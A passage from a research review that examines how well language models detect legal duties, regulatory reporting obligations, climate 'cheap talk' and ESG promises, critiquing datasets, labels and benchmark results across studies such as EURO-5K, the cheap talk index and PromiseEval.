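With "will", the network gave a higher confidence score to a permission implying a promise than to a promise implying a permission, which is the wrong way round. Ichida and Meneguzzi suspect the training data, which consisted of 570,000 pairs of present-tense sentences describing everyday scenes and included hardly any examples of people undertaking to do something.

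The paper gives examples for the contract pairs rather than an overall accuracy, and no current model is trained on such narrow data. Training on LexDeMod's leases would also have taught the model that "will" can signal an obligation, since it is the second most common trigger for obligations there. The paper is still useful as a warning about test material, because good results on "shall" and "must" don't show whether a model reads "we will" correctly.

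The network also had trouble with promises because it could match the verbs in two clauses and miss differences in what the parties had agreed to do. For example, it gave a score of 0.92 to the claim that a clause requiring arbitration in Tampa, Florida, entailed one requiring it in St. Petersburg, Florida.

### Reporting duties in EU law

A single regulatory act can impose duties on companies, national governments and the regulator itself. In *EURO-5K*, Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues (2026) searched European Union law for duties to report information to an authority. The European Commission wants to cut the burden of such reporting by 25%, which is difficult without a list of what the law requires.

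This category is narrow. It includes "Member States shall notify the Commission", but not a duty to treat drinking water safely or a duty to make information public, since the public is not a supervisor. It also excludes a sentence specifying what an annual report "shall include", because that sentence assumes another provision requires the report. All of these sentences contain "shall", so that word alone doesn't distinguish them.

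The dataset has 5,253 sentences from 136 EU acts, and a third of the sentences impose reporting duties. Legal experts at the Commission's research centre first annotated the data, but Koniaris and colleagues found the annotations too noisy to use directly. They cleaned them with fixed rules, a review by Claude Sonnet 4 and independent checks by two people. Agreement between the two people was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance. Koniaris and colleagues also deliberately included 532 difficult sentences that resemble reporting duties but aren't.

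The researchers held back 788 sentences for testing, 263 of them reporting duties. The fine-tuned models had to mark the exact text that contained the duty.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Grammatical rules | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five examples in the prompt | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
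| Legal-BERT, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Saul 7B (legal), fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The keyword search was nearly always right when it flagged a sentence, but it missed 203 of the 263 duties. It flagged only sentences with both a modal word and a reporting verb such as "submit". Because the annotation rules already required mandatory language, most of the misses probably came from the verb requirement, so they are weaker evidence against modal words than they seem.

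Legal pretraining, meaning extra exposure to legal text before the task-specific training, made little difference. Legal-BERT beat ordinary BERT by 1.8 points, which was within the range of chance, and Saul beat Mistral, the model it is built on, by 0.3. When mistakes were counted by whole sentences instead of exact spans, BERT made 43 and Legal-BERT 44. When training could adjust only a small part of the model, the gain was again 1.8 points and not significant, although the paper's abstract calls legal pretraining "clearly beneficial" in that setting. Legal pretraining mainly helped when labelled examples were very scarce. With only ten, Saul reached nearly half its final performance while the general models performed poorly. By about 3,000 examples, the difference had disappeared.

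The row for Llama with five examples is the most relevant to someone with a new kind of document and no training data. Llama found 94% of the duties in that setting, but more than a third of its flags were wrong. Even the fine-tuned Llama's precision would fall on complete legal acts, where reporting duties are rarer. They made up about one sentence in six in the original annotations, compared with one in three in the test set. If the error rates stayed the same, precision at the lower proportion would be just over 70%. This estimate may be too pessimistic because the test set contains difficult sentences.

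Koniaris and colleagues also tested the models on 257 reporting duties from financial regulation, collected by other researchers. Saul found 90% of them and ordinary BERT 84%. Llama, the best model on the original test, found only 68%. Some of the missed duties fall outside the stricter EURO-5K definition, but all the models were tested on the same list. A ranking of models on one body of law may therefore not hold on another.

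### The duties that a modal search missed

In the United States, an agency that wants to issue a regulation must publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, wanted to know whether comments to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed what its rules required, so they needed a list of the separate duties in each proposed and final rule.

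In the first step of their pipeline, a program analyses the grammar of each sentence and picks out those with an expression from a fixed list, such as "must", "shall", "is required to" or "may". GPT-5 then checks each candidate, fills in a form with a fixed set of answers, and splits sentences that contain several duties. Finally, a second pass searches the rule section by section for duties that the first search missed and sends them to GPT-5 for the same check.

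In the proposed rule used as the baseline, the first search, based on modal words, found 569 duties, about two-thirds of the eventual total. The second pass found another 278, typically passive constructions or duties inside definitions. In an invented example, a rule defines "compliant fuel" as fuel that an accredited laboratory has tested within the past month. If another section allows only compliant fuel to be sold, the definition imposes monthly testing without using "must" or "shall".

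The human check covered only 66 extracted duties, all from a different rule, on renewable fuels, which the researchers had used in developing the pipeline. Both researchers rated every duty and agreed on all 66, rating 53 good, 10 borderline and 3 bad. They report a precision of 95%, which counts the borderline cases as correct. Counting them as incorrect would lower it to 80%. Nobody has measured recall, and people did not separately check the 278 additions, so the true number of duties in the baseline rule could be higher or lower than 847.

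In all three bad items, the pipeline had read sentences of the form "EPA may publish" as binding on the regulated companies, although such sentences give the agency a choice. As with "Tenant shall be entitled to", the pipeline was wrong about who was bound.

Fan and Yao then tried to measure how each duty had changed between the proposal and the final rule. Their program compared the wording of the two versions and classed close matches as editorial changes and looser ones as substantive. They also read 150 pairs themselves, without seeing the program's answers, and judged whether a regulated company would have to behave differently. Their agreement with each other on whether a change was editorial or substantive was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, while the program's agreement with their final labels was 0.14. They judged at most a fifth of the changes the program classed as editorial to be so.

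That result is a serious concern for anyone who tracks successive versions of a company's policy. Changing "within 30 days" to "within 90 days" alters one number in a long sentence, so a textual similarity score will barely change.

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of extraction to most US federal rulemaking. In *DOCKET*, they used GPT-5-mini to extract about 676,000 provisions from the proposed and final rules of 44 federal agencies. These provisions include duties, permissions, prohibitions, conditions and exceptions, as well as commands with no modal word, such as "demonstrate acceptable performance". Human annotators checked 50 labels from each of eleven steps in the wider pipeline and accepted 95% of them.

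This kind of check can catch provisions the model extracted wrongly, but not those it missed. Spangher and colleagues found an average of 18 provisions per proposed rule, compared with more than 400 in the rulemakings that Fan and Yao analysed. Much of that gap must come from the choice of rules, since Fan and Yao favoured proposals that had attracted a lot of attention, and many federal rules are short. Neither pipeline's recall was measured, so the share of the gap due to missed provisions is unknown.

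### From binding texts to voluntary promises

All of these documents are legally binding, so the annotators could assume that a sentence worded as a duty was one. They only had to decide who owed the duty and what kind it was. None of the label sets has a category for a sentence that merely sounds like a duty.

Suppose a contract contains the sentence "The Company shall take appropriate steps to ensure transparency." LexDeMod's scheme would label it an obligation of the company, triggered by "shall", just like a duty to pay rent. That label is reasonable in a contract, because a court can decide what "appropriate" requires. If the same sentence appeared on the company's website, with no outsider to interpret it, it would commit the company to nothing definite. A model could label both sentences correctly by LexDeMod's standard without distinguishing between them.

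A voluntary promise also usually lacks a second party who is owed something. In a lease, the tenant's duty to pay matches the landlord's entitlement to the rent, and the landlord has every reason to notice a missed payment. When an AI company writes that it will test its models before release, often nobody holds a matching entitlement, so LexDeMod's most distinctive feature doesn't apply.

These datasets also exclude two kinds of sentence that are common in company documents. LexDeMod includes only sentences that name a party, so it would exclude "Findings will be shared". EURO-5K requires mandatory language, which rules out "we publish the score within 30 days".

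## Corporate climate reports: detecting greenwashing from text

Companies' annual and sustainability reports contain many voluntary climate promises. Researchers who apply language models to these reports are mostly looking for greenwashing, which the Oxford English Dictionary defines as misleading the public by falsely representing a company or product as environmentally responsible. A hollow commitment can be greenwashing, but so can a false emissions figure or a report that leaves out a coal mine.

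### A large problem split into small ones

*Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) surveys 61 scientific works. Most address a smaller task that might help detect greenwashing. The table shows the main tasks and typical results for the better models. Most of the percentages are F1 scores.

| Question about a passage | Results |
|---|---|
| Is it about climate? | Above 90% |
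| Which topic does it cover, such as governance or targets? | Usually above 80% |
| Does it present climate change as a risk or an opportunity? | Mostly above 80% |
| Does it claim that a product or company is good for the environment? | About 84% |
| Does it contain a commitment or action? | 81% |
| Is it specific? | 77% |
| Does the company support or oppose a climate policy? | 31% to 57%, depending on how strict the scoring is |
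| Does it use a fallacy or another deceptive argument? | 59% to 79% |

The top scores are high partly because these tasks depend heavily on vocabulary. One ClimateBERT classifier, for example, labels "The company produced 10 million solar panels this year" as climate-related, but not the same sentence with "computers" instead of "solar panels". For a company that makes only solar panels, the first sentence is an ordinary production figure.

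None of these tasks is greenwashing detection, and Calamai and colleagues found no dataset of verified greenwashing cases for testing it. They say such a dataset is hard to build because definitions are vague, the facts needed to judge a claim may be spread over several documents, and judging it takes expertise and sometimes debate. A researcher who publishes a list of greenwashing companies also risks being sued for defamation, they add.

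Without verified cases of greenwashing, there are no gold labels, so nobody can calculate a detector's precision or recall. Any reported accuracy must measure something other than how well the detector identifies greenwashing. Calamai and colleagues call an untested prediction that a company is greenwashing "unfounded at best, and misleading or even defamatory at worst".

An early attempt shows what can stand in for the missing labels. Capetz, Chance and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Language Models to Detect Greenwashing*, asked experts to judge whether each of ten passages carried a greenwashing risk. They fitted a formula to those ten answers, used it to label about 1,300 more passages, and fine-tuned a model on the result. Each input to the formula is 1 if the passage has the feature and 0 if it doesn't:

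score = 0.71 × positive tone + 0.14 × commitment − 0.86 × specific detail − 0.71 × hedging phrase

Another function converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, and a passage counts as risky above 0.67. Trying all sixteen combinations of inputs shows that a passage is risky exactly when its tone is positive and it has neither a specific detail nor a hedging phrase. Whether it contains a commitment makes no difference, and adding a hedge is enough to stop it from counting as risky. The researchers let hedges lower the risk because companies making honest claims often word them cautiously, but hedges are also a standard way to weaken a promise.

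The model's average accuracy, measured as agreement with the formula, was 86% on reports from six oil and technology companies. The model found no overall risk at any of the six, including the oil and gas producer APA, whose emissions were very high for a company of its kind. The experts had also given opposite answers on two passages with the same values for all four features, so no formula based on those features could have matched both answers. Capetz and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and acknowledge most of these problems.

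### The cheap talk index

The most influential measure of vague climate promises comes from *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024). It uses ClimateBERT, a small language model further trained on about two million paragraphs of climate-related news, research abstracts and company reports. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the model to give each climate paragraph two labels.

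- **Commitment or action:** the paragraph contains targets for the future or actions already taken in the past.
- **Specific:** the paragraph has clear, tangible details, particular to the company, about events, goals, actions or explanations that affect or clarify its operations, strategy or objectives.

Neither label measures whether a commitment is firm. The invented examples below show how the definitions would apply to short paragraphs.

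| Paragraph | Commitment or action | Specific | Firm commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We aim to cut emissions from our own sites by 40% by 2030." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "In 2019 we fitted solar panels to our Leeds warehouse." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "We will reduce the emissions of our delivery fleet." | Yes | No | Yes |

The second paragraph contains no promise, and only the wording of the third obliges the company to act. A report can therefore have a low share of vague paragraphs without binding the company to anything.

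A paragraph can also mix several promises. One dated target may get a paragraph labeled "specific" even if the rest is slogans. Splitting the text into sentences may not solve this, because ClimateBERT's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-commitment* warns that the commitment model was trained on paragraphs and may perform poorly on sentences.

According to the *Dataset Card for climate_specificity*, experts labelled 1,000 paragraphs for training and 320 for testing on the specificity task. Calamai and colleagues report that the experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.17, where 0 is the level expected by chance. If specific and non-specific paragraphs were equally common, two coders with that alpha would disagree on about 41% of them, compared with 50% if they labelled at random. Applying the definition of specificity takes a lot of judgment, since one reader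 may find a detail "tangible" that another finds generic.

ClimateBERT's F1 against the final labels was 0.81 for commitments and actions and 0.77 for specificity. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.76 and 0.75, so the purpose-built language model had almost no advantage on specificity.

The cheap talk index combines the two labels. For company i in year t, in the notation of Bingler and colleagues:

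CTI<sub>i,t</sub> = (COMMIT ∩ NONSPEC)<sub>i,t</sub> ÷ COMMIT<sub>i,t</sub>

COMMIT is the number of paragraphs with a commitment or action, and the numerator counts those that are also non-specific. Suppose the annual report of an invented company, Norvik Cement, has 60 paragraphs about climate, of which 25 contain a commitment or action, and 15 of those 25 are non-specific. Norvik's index is 15 ÷ 25, or 0.60. If Norvik deletes five of the non-specific paragraphs the next year, its index falls to 10 ÷ 20, or 0.50, although it has promised nothing new. A rival whose only commitment or action is one vague pledge scores 1.00, the worst possible result.

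Classification errors change these numbers predictably. If the 25 paragraphs are correct but the specificity model mislabels a quarter of both the vague and the specific ones, Norvik's measured index would be about 0.55 instead of 0.60. A competitor with a true index of 0.20 would come out at 0.35. The gap between them would shrink from 0.40 to 0.20, and with only 25 paragraphs each, chance could shrink it further. The index is therefore better suited to comparing large groups of companies than to singling out individual ones.

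### What cheap talk goes with

Bingler and colleagues calculated the index for 14,584 annual reports from the roughly 1,500 companies in the MSCI World stock index, covering 2010 to 2020. Climate commitments increased by nearly 20% over the period, while non-specific commitments increased by almost 80% relative to specific ones. Among financial companies, commitments grew by more than 150% and cheap talk by more than 60%.

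They also compared companies involved in each of three climate initiatives with others in the same sector and year. Companies that publicly supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, which recommends what to report, had an index 0.03 to 0.08 higher, depending on the statistical model. Companies that investors had targeted through the Climate Action 100+ campaign had an index about 0.04 to 0.06 lower. Having or planning an emissions target checked by the Science Based Targets initiative made no clear difference.

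Bingler and colleagues conclude that investor pressure works best. That is plausible, but investors chose which companies to target, and those companies may have differed from others in ways the statistical controls did not account for.

The evidence that companies with a higher cheap talk index increase their emissions more is mixed. Bingler and colleagues found no significant relationship between the index and emissions growth over the full period from 2010 to 2020. From 2017 to 2020, companies with a higher index increased their total emissions faster, but that total includes emissions from suppliers and customers, which companies control least. For emissions from companies' own operations and purchased energy, the relationship was significant in only one of two statistical models.

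Companies with more negative news about environmental incidents also scored higher on the cheap talk index, and companies with higher scores had more negative news the following year. Companies may use vague promises to repair their image, or vague promises may be a sign of poor management that leads to trouble later, and the results fit both explanations.

None of these tests checks whether a company kept its promises. Its emissions wouldn't reliably show this either, since they can rise because of an acquisition even if the company meets every specific target in its report, or fall because of low demand even if it breaks all its promises.

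### Newer models, the same labels

More capable models have barely improved scores on the two tasks behind the index. *Climate-Eval* (Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters on 25 climate tasks, including these two, giving the models either no examples or five.

| Model | Commitment, no examples | Commitment, five examples | Specificity, no examples | Specificity, five examples |
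|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| ClimateGPT 13B | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

No model scored higher than 0.71 on commitments or 0.79 on specificity. With five examples, the small Llama did slightly better on commitments than the Llama almost nine times its size. ClimateGPT, a version of the older Llama 2 further trained on climate text, did worse than the newer general models.

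*Climate-ModernBERT* (Yu, Raj and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to ClimateBERT from the same group and others. They trained 21 variants of a more modern small model on different mixtures of academic, web and machine-written climate text, then fine-tuned the variants and the original ClimateBERT in the same way. The table gives F1 as a percentage, using the best variant for each task.

| Task | ClimateBERT | Best new variant |
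|---|---|---|
| Recognising climate text | 97.5 | 95.7 |
| Recognising a net-zero or reduction target | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| Recognising a commitment or action | 70.9 | 71.9 |
| Recognising specificity | 67.8 | 71.5 |

ClimateBERT's scores for the last two tasks are lower here than in the original work, probably because of differences in training and scoring. A model can tell almost perfectly whether a paragraph contains a net-zero target, which companies state in a few standard phrases, but it has far more trouble identifying commitments in general. The one-point gain on commitments is smaller than the variation between training runs.

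The variant that scored highest on specificity, at 71.5, scored lowest on commitments, at 59.5. The cheap talk index needs both labels, so choosing a model by its better score alone would be a mistake. Yu and colleagues also found that adding machine-written text to the academic training material consistently hurt performance on commitments.

Neither paper tested the leading commercial models, which might score higher, but the labels limit how much a higher score would mean. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek, 2025) re-tested six models on 29 climate datasets, including the two behind the index. A classifier based on word frequencies had an average F1 of 69.2% across the 29 datasets, almost the same as the 69.8% for GPT-4o-mini with no examples in its prompt. The best fine-tuned model averaged 74.7%.

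The researchers then read 503 of GPT-4o-mini's apparent errors. The model was clearly wrong in 44.6% of them and the gold label in 16.6%. In the other 38.8%, more than one label was defensible or the right one was unclear. Fine-tuned models may therefore score higher partly because they learn the annotators' habits and mistakes. On a task like specificity, where the annotators barely agreed, a model that labeled every paragraph sensibly could still get a mediocre score.

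### From wording to conduct

A different kind of test compares companies' wording with what they do, instead of relying on annotators. Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025), in *Discourse vs emissions*, applied the ClimateBERT classifiers to reports by 828 companies listed in the United States and compared the results with the companies' emissions. Larger and higher-emitting companies had slightly more commitments and specific actions than others, although these did not consistently come with numerical targets. Hassani and colleagues had expected high emitters to make vaguer commitments, or none. They also found that reports from different sectors used similar language, which they interpret as companies imitating each other.

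The study's design makes it hard to draw conclusions about companies' conduct. It has one report per company, so it can't show whether emissions fell after a promise. It also uses total emissions, which tend to be higher at large companies, and large companies can afford longer, more detailed reports. Data on suppliers' and customers' emissions were missing for 307 of the 828 companies.

The way the researchers classified whole reports probably overstated the number of commitments. They kept only paragraphs containing certain keywords, among them "net zero", "emission reduction", "cutting emissions" and "climate target". Such paragraphs are more likely than others to contain a commitment. They then counted a report as making commitments if more than 40% of the remaining paragraphs contained one. A report at 41% therefore got the same label as one at 95% and a different label from one at 39%.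 They used the same threshold for specificity. The paper also appears to swap two of its labels, calling a report "reduction" when only net-zero pledges pass the threshold and "netzero" when only reduction targets do. If the researchers' program did the same, the results for those two groups are swapped.

Official penalties are a more direct sign of misconduct than emissions. *DeepGreen* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used them to test a measure of greenwashing based on 9,369 annual reports from companies listed in mainland China between 2021 and 2023. A language model picks out "green" keywords from the environmental section of a report, then judges whether each refers to a real improvement or is only symbolic. Xu and colleagues checked random samples from both steps and found the model highly reliable.

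The study then combined the text results with environmental ratings from an outside agency to classify each company as greenwashing or not. Companies classified as greenwashing were more likely to incur environmental penalties. The relationship was weaker for large companies, those with many green assets and those with environmentally minded investors.

However, the measure includes an environmental rating, which already reflects conduct. A company that pollutes heavily may have a poor rating and receive more penalties, whatever its annual report says. Showing that the report's wording adds information would require comparing the combined measure with the rating alone. Xu and colleagues ran further checks, including matching similar companies and a placebo test, and treat the relationship as causal. Those checks address other differences between companies, but they don't separate the contribution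 of the text from that of the rating.

A pollution penalty does not show that a company misled anyone, because a factory can exceed its discharge limit without having promised anything about discharges. Penalties also depend on where inspectors look, so a company may avoid them because nobody has inspected its sites.

A direct test would check whether companies had kept each checkable promise by its deadline. Many reports don't give enough detail for this. A more recent study of climate transition plans by Tom Calamai and co-authors found that 80% of the plans contained at most two quantified planned measures. Nearly 47% of the proposed actions were generic and did not specify which part of the organisation they covered. They conclude that the main obstacle is what companies disclose, which a better model cannot change.

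### When companies write for machines

A measure that works on old reports may fail once companies know about it. Bingler and colleagues chose a language model over a list of keywords partly for this reason. They cite a 2021 working paper by Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, *How to talk when a machine is listening*, which shows that companies adjust the wording of their disclosures to suit the algorithms that process them.

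A model is harder to game than a published word list, but only if it relies on more than individual words. Calamai and colleagues describe an experiment with marketing tweets in which swapping characters or words disrupted models that detect green claims. Word counts also do well on many climate tasks, which suggests that models may be relying on individual words there too.

Nobody appears to have shown that companies tailor their reports to ClimateBERT in particular. The reports in the original cheap talk study can't have been tailored to it, since they end with 2020 and the model came out in 2021. Later reports could have been, and a company could easily improve its score on the index. Norvik Cement could replace "We are committed to a low-carbon future" with "At its meeting in Lyon on 3 June, our twelve-member Sustainability Council reaffirmed our commitment to a low-carbon future." The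 new version promises no more than the old one, but it arguably meets the definition of "specific" because it gives tangible details about an event at the company.

Formatting could have the same effect. If Norvik merged five of its fifteen vague paragraphs with neighbouring specific ones, and the model labelled the merged paragraphs as specific, its index would fall from 0.60 to 0.50 with no change in wording. An analyst can guard against this by comparing the promises from one year to the next, instead of the share of paragraphs labelled vague.

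A company can also stop talking about its climate plans, a practice known as greenhushing. This removes both vague promises and checkable ones. An index that counts only the commitments a company still makes could give it a better score for withdrawing the others.

### Regulators as a source of verified cases

Calamai and colleagues recommend building the missing dataset of greenwashing cases from third-party decisions, such as rulings by the UK's Advertising Standards Authority. A regulator can demand evidence that researchers never see, and quoting its ruling carries less risk of defamation than making a new accusation.

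The honest examples in such a dataset would be less certain than the misleading ones. A ruling against an advertisement is good evidence that it was misleading, but the absence of a ruling may only mean that nobody complained. Advertisements are also short and aimed at consumers, so a model trained on them might do badly on annual reports, as the LexDeMod model trained on leases did on employment contracts.

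The survey cites a 2022 sweep of 247 businesses by Australia's consumer regulator, which found misleading environmental claims at 57% of them. An international network of consumer protection agencies reported the same for 40% of about 500 business websites in 2020. A program that flagged every business in the Australian sweep would therefore have a precision of 57% without analyzing any text.

Greenwashing is much rarer among individual passages than among companies, because a company with one misleading claim may also publish hundreds of harmless paragraphs. Calamai and colleagues calculate that a model's F1 would drop from 90% on a balanced test set to 47% if only 5% of the passages belonged to the target category. A regulator could still use such a model to decide which reports to read first, but not to estimate how common greenwashing is.

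## Company promises and the evidence for them

Besides climate targets, a company's yearly ESG report, which covers environmental, social and governance matters, may promise safer factories or fairer hiring. A reader judging such a promise will look for signs that the company is acting on it. PromiseEval, a 2025 competition in the yearly SemEval series of language-processing contests, tested whether language models can do the same. *SemEval-2025 Task 6* (Chen, Seki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and *ML-Promise* (Seki, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's dataset.

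### Four labels for a passage

ML-Promise has 3,010 passages from ESG reports in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Annotators answered up to four questions about each passage.

| Label | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Does the company state a principle, commitment or strategy on an ESG matter? | Yes, no |
| Evidence | Does the passage show the company acting on the promise? | Yes, no |
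| Clarity | How well does the evidence support the promise? | Clear, not clear, misleading |
| Timing | When could a reader check the result? | Within 2 years, in 2 to 5 years, in more than 5 years, other |

This definition of a promise is very broad. It includes principles such as diversity and inclusion, and even descriptions of a protocol. The competition data has a timing label, "already", for results that a reader can check now. Of the 1,000 English passages, 755 contain a promise, and 424 of those promises (56%) have the label "already", which means they concern things the company has done or is doing.

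One published example shows how the four labels work together. A retailer reports that it began introducing new shopping baskets in February 2021 and that 27 stores were using them by March 2023. By then, more than 2,000 stores also had food-collection boxes made from ocean plastic. The passage ends, "We will continue to promote community-based SDGs initiatives," referring to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The annotators labelled the passage as follows.

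- **Promise:** yes, in the last sentence.
- **Evidence:** yes, in the sentences about baskets and boxes.
- **Clarity:** clear, presumably because the evidence gives dates and numbers of stores.
- **Timing:** within 2 years, although the promise has no deadline.

The promise still commits the retailer to very little. The retailer could remove every basket and box, sponsor one village fair, and say that it had continued to promote community-based initiatives. The label "Clear" describes the evidence, so an analyst who took it as a rating of the promise would give this company too much credit. Chen and colleagues want annotators to separate substantive promises from superficial statements, but the dataset has no label for a promise that is too vague to break.

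In another example, a carmaker promises to speed up the move to electric vehicles and introduce driver-assistance technology, with the aim of ending traffic accidents. As evidence, it offers a plan to improve product quality and reduce problems for customers. The annotators labelled this evidence misleading because it doesn't support the promise. Anyone looking for greenwashing would want to find such cases, but the competition data has only 43 of them in about 4,300 passages, so a model could ignore the label and lose very little accuracy.

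If a promise has several pieces of evidence and one is unclear, the guidelines require annotators to label the whole set "not clear". The rule is deliberately strict so that users can investigate possible greenwashing. A company can therefore get a worse label by adding one unclear example to three strong ones.

### The hardest label

The table compares the ranges of annotator agreement (Cohen's kappa) across all five languages with results on the English passages. Seki and colleagues tested GPT-4o with instructions alone, then with the six most similar labelled passages added to the prompt. The last column gives the competing teams' best score on each label.

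| Label | Agreement (kappa) | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, six examples | Best team in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 0.65–0.96 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Evidence | 0.71–0.88 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Clarity | 0.62–0.80 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Timing | 0.60–0.89 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Clarity was the hardest label for GPT-4o in the researchers' own English test, and timing was the hardest for the competing teams. The two tests used different sets of passages, so their scores are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues call these the two hardest labels and suggest they are more subjective, since annotators agreed less on them.

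No system won in every language. In English, the team CSCU came first using GPT-4o, with an overall score of 0.678, just ahead of the organisers' system, which used GPT-4o with retrieved examples and scored 0.677. A team using Llama 3.1 70B with step-by-step instructions won in French with 0.677. The organisers' system beat every team in Japanese and Korean. Systems that were good at finding promises were not necessarily good at judging them. QM-AI had the best English score for promises but scored only 0.22 on clarity.

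Even the high scores for finding promises may not show much skill. By Seki and colleagues' label counts, 84.5% of the English passages contain a promise. A program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.92 for the "yes" category, higher than GPT-4o's 0.87, but its F1 averaged over "yes" and "no" would be only 0.46. Seki and colleagues do not specify which kind of F1 they used, so GPT-4o may have done much better than this program or slightly worse.

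### Large models level with small ones

*ESGPT* (Lee and Kim, 2026) includes the English part of PromiseEval in ESGU-Bench, a benchmark of 9,514 items about ESG texts. The benchmark's commitment category has 1,784 items from five tasks. Two tasks come from PromiseEval and cover whether a passage contains a promise (400 items) and timing (400). The other three are ClimateBERT tasks and cover recognising commitments or actions (320), specificity (320), and net-zero or reduction targets (344).

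Lee and Kim also made their own model, ESGPT, by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 30,000 examples, mostly about ESG. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for ESGPT and some of the general models, which had no examples in their prompts. The last column covers multiple-choice questions about sustainability standards.

| Model | Commitment | Questions about standards |
|---|---|---|
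| ESGPT (8B) | 73.4 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.3 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.6 | 65.6 |

With 1,784 items, a gap of a point or two may be due to chance, so GPT-5.1 did about as well on commitments as a Llama model small enough to run on a good home computer. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

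Lee and Kim don't report what a program would score by always choosing the most common label in each task. For the two PromiseEval tasks, that score can be estimated from the competition's 1,000 English passages, of which 75.5% contain a promise and 42.4% have the most common timing label, "already". If the 800 benchmark items have the same proportions, the program would get about 472 right, or 59%.

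Two of the climate tasks have two possible labels each, so the most common label in each must cover at least half the items. The net-zero task has three, so its most common label must cover at least a third. The program would therefore get at least 435 of the 984 climate items right, and at least 907 of 1,784 (51%) across all five tasks.

The true figure is probably higher, because labels are rarely spread so evenly. If the most common labels covered about 75% of the climate items, the program would score as well as GPT-5.1. So GPT-5.1's 67.7% is at most 17 points better than guessing, and possibly much less.

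### Weak reading or unfamiliar conventions?

The general models may have misinterpreted the passages, or they may only have lacked information about how the annotators used the labels. Several results favour the second explanation, at least for the gap between ESGPT and the others.

GPT-5.1 did about 10 points better than the small Llama on questions about standards, but its advantage almost disappeared on commitments. If the commitment tasks mainly required careful reading, a more capable model should have done better there too. But fine-tuning raised Qwen3 8B's score by nearly 8 points, and the same training raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 67.0% to 72.0%. The training examples included 1,600 from the French and Japanese versions of the two PromiseEval tasks, translated into English. Lee and Kim found no overlap with the test items, but the French and Japanese annotators followed the same guidelines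 as the English ones.

Some of those guidelines are impossible to guess. Annotators count the time from the report's publication, and if several measures support one promise, they use the longest period. They usually put scientific developments in the category "longer than 5 years" and market ambitions in "2–5 years". Lee and Kim's published timing prompt lists the possible labels but explains none of this, so a careful human reader with the same prompt would also get many items wrong.

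Seki and colleagues' results with GPT-4o support the same explanation. Giving the model six labelled examples raised its scores for clarity and timing in all five languages. It could learn from the examples how the annotators applied the labels, but they are unlikely to have improved its understanding of sentences. Its scores for finding promises fell slightly in French, Japanese and Korean.

Conventions don't explain everything, because ESGPT still got more than a quarter of the commitment items wrong. More training data did not help, as it scored 71.7% with 50,000 examples and 71.2% with all the available data. Some of the remaining errors probably come from unreliable gold labels, especially for specificity, on which the experts barely agreed. Separate scores for the five tasks would help show whether ESGPT improved by learning conventions. A gain mostly on the two PromiseEval tasks, whose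 conventions it was trained on, would point to conventions, while a similar gain on the climate tasks, which were absent from its training data, would suggest that it had become better at interpreting the text.

### Safety training and a United Nations pathway

Lee and Kim publish five test items, two of them about commitments, with the answers of five models: ESGPT, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. Lee and Kim picked the items as illustrations, so the answers don't show how common errors are.

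In the first passage, a company reports that all staff in safety-sensitive positions receive "extensive safety training" and that only people assessed as competent may do safety-sensitive tasks unsupervised. The prompt asked whether the passage included "an ESG target, commitment, or promise". The four general models answered no, but ESGPT answered yes, which matches the gold label.

The gold label is right by PromiseEval's definition of a promise, which covers strategies and descriptions of protocols. But the prompt didn't include that definition, and in ordinary English a company that describes its training has not promised anything, so "No" was a reasonable answer.

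For someone monitoring the company, "yes" is still the more useful answer. The company says what it regularly does, and the words "all" and "only" allow no exceptions. An inspector could disprove the statement by finding one unassessed worker doing a safety-sensitive task alone. AI companies' safety frameworks also describe some practices in the present tense. However, the safety-training passage doesn't say that the training will continue, so the company could end it next year without breaking a promise. A separate label for current practice would capture this better than a yes or no.

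Lee and Kim believe that ESGPT recognised an implicit commitment. But it may have answered correctly because it had learned to favour "yes", since 76% of the French passages and 90% of the Japanese passages in the competition data contain promises. One correct answer isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

In the second item, a company report cites the United Nations Environment Programme on what limiting global warming to 1.5°C will involve, including expanding renewable energy, phasing out coal and moving to electric transport. Under the gold label, this is not a climate commitment or action, because the company describes a path for the whole world and promises nothing itself. All five models, including ESGPT, classified it as one.

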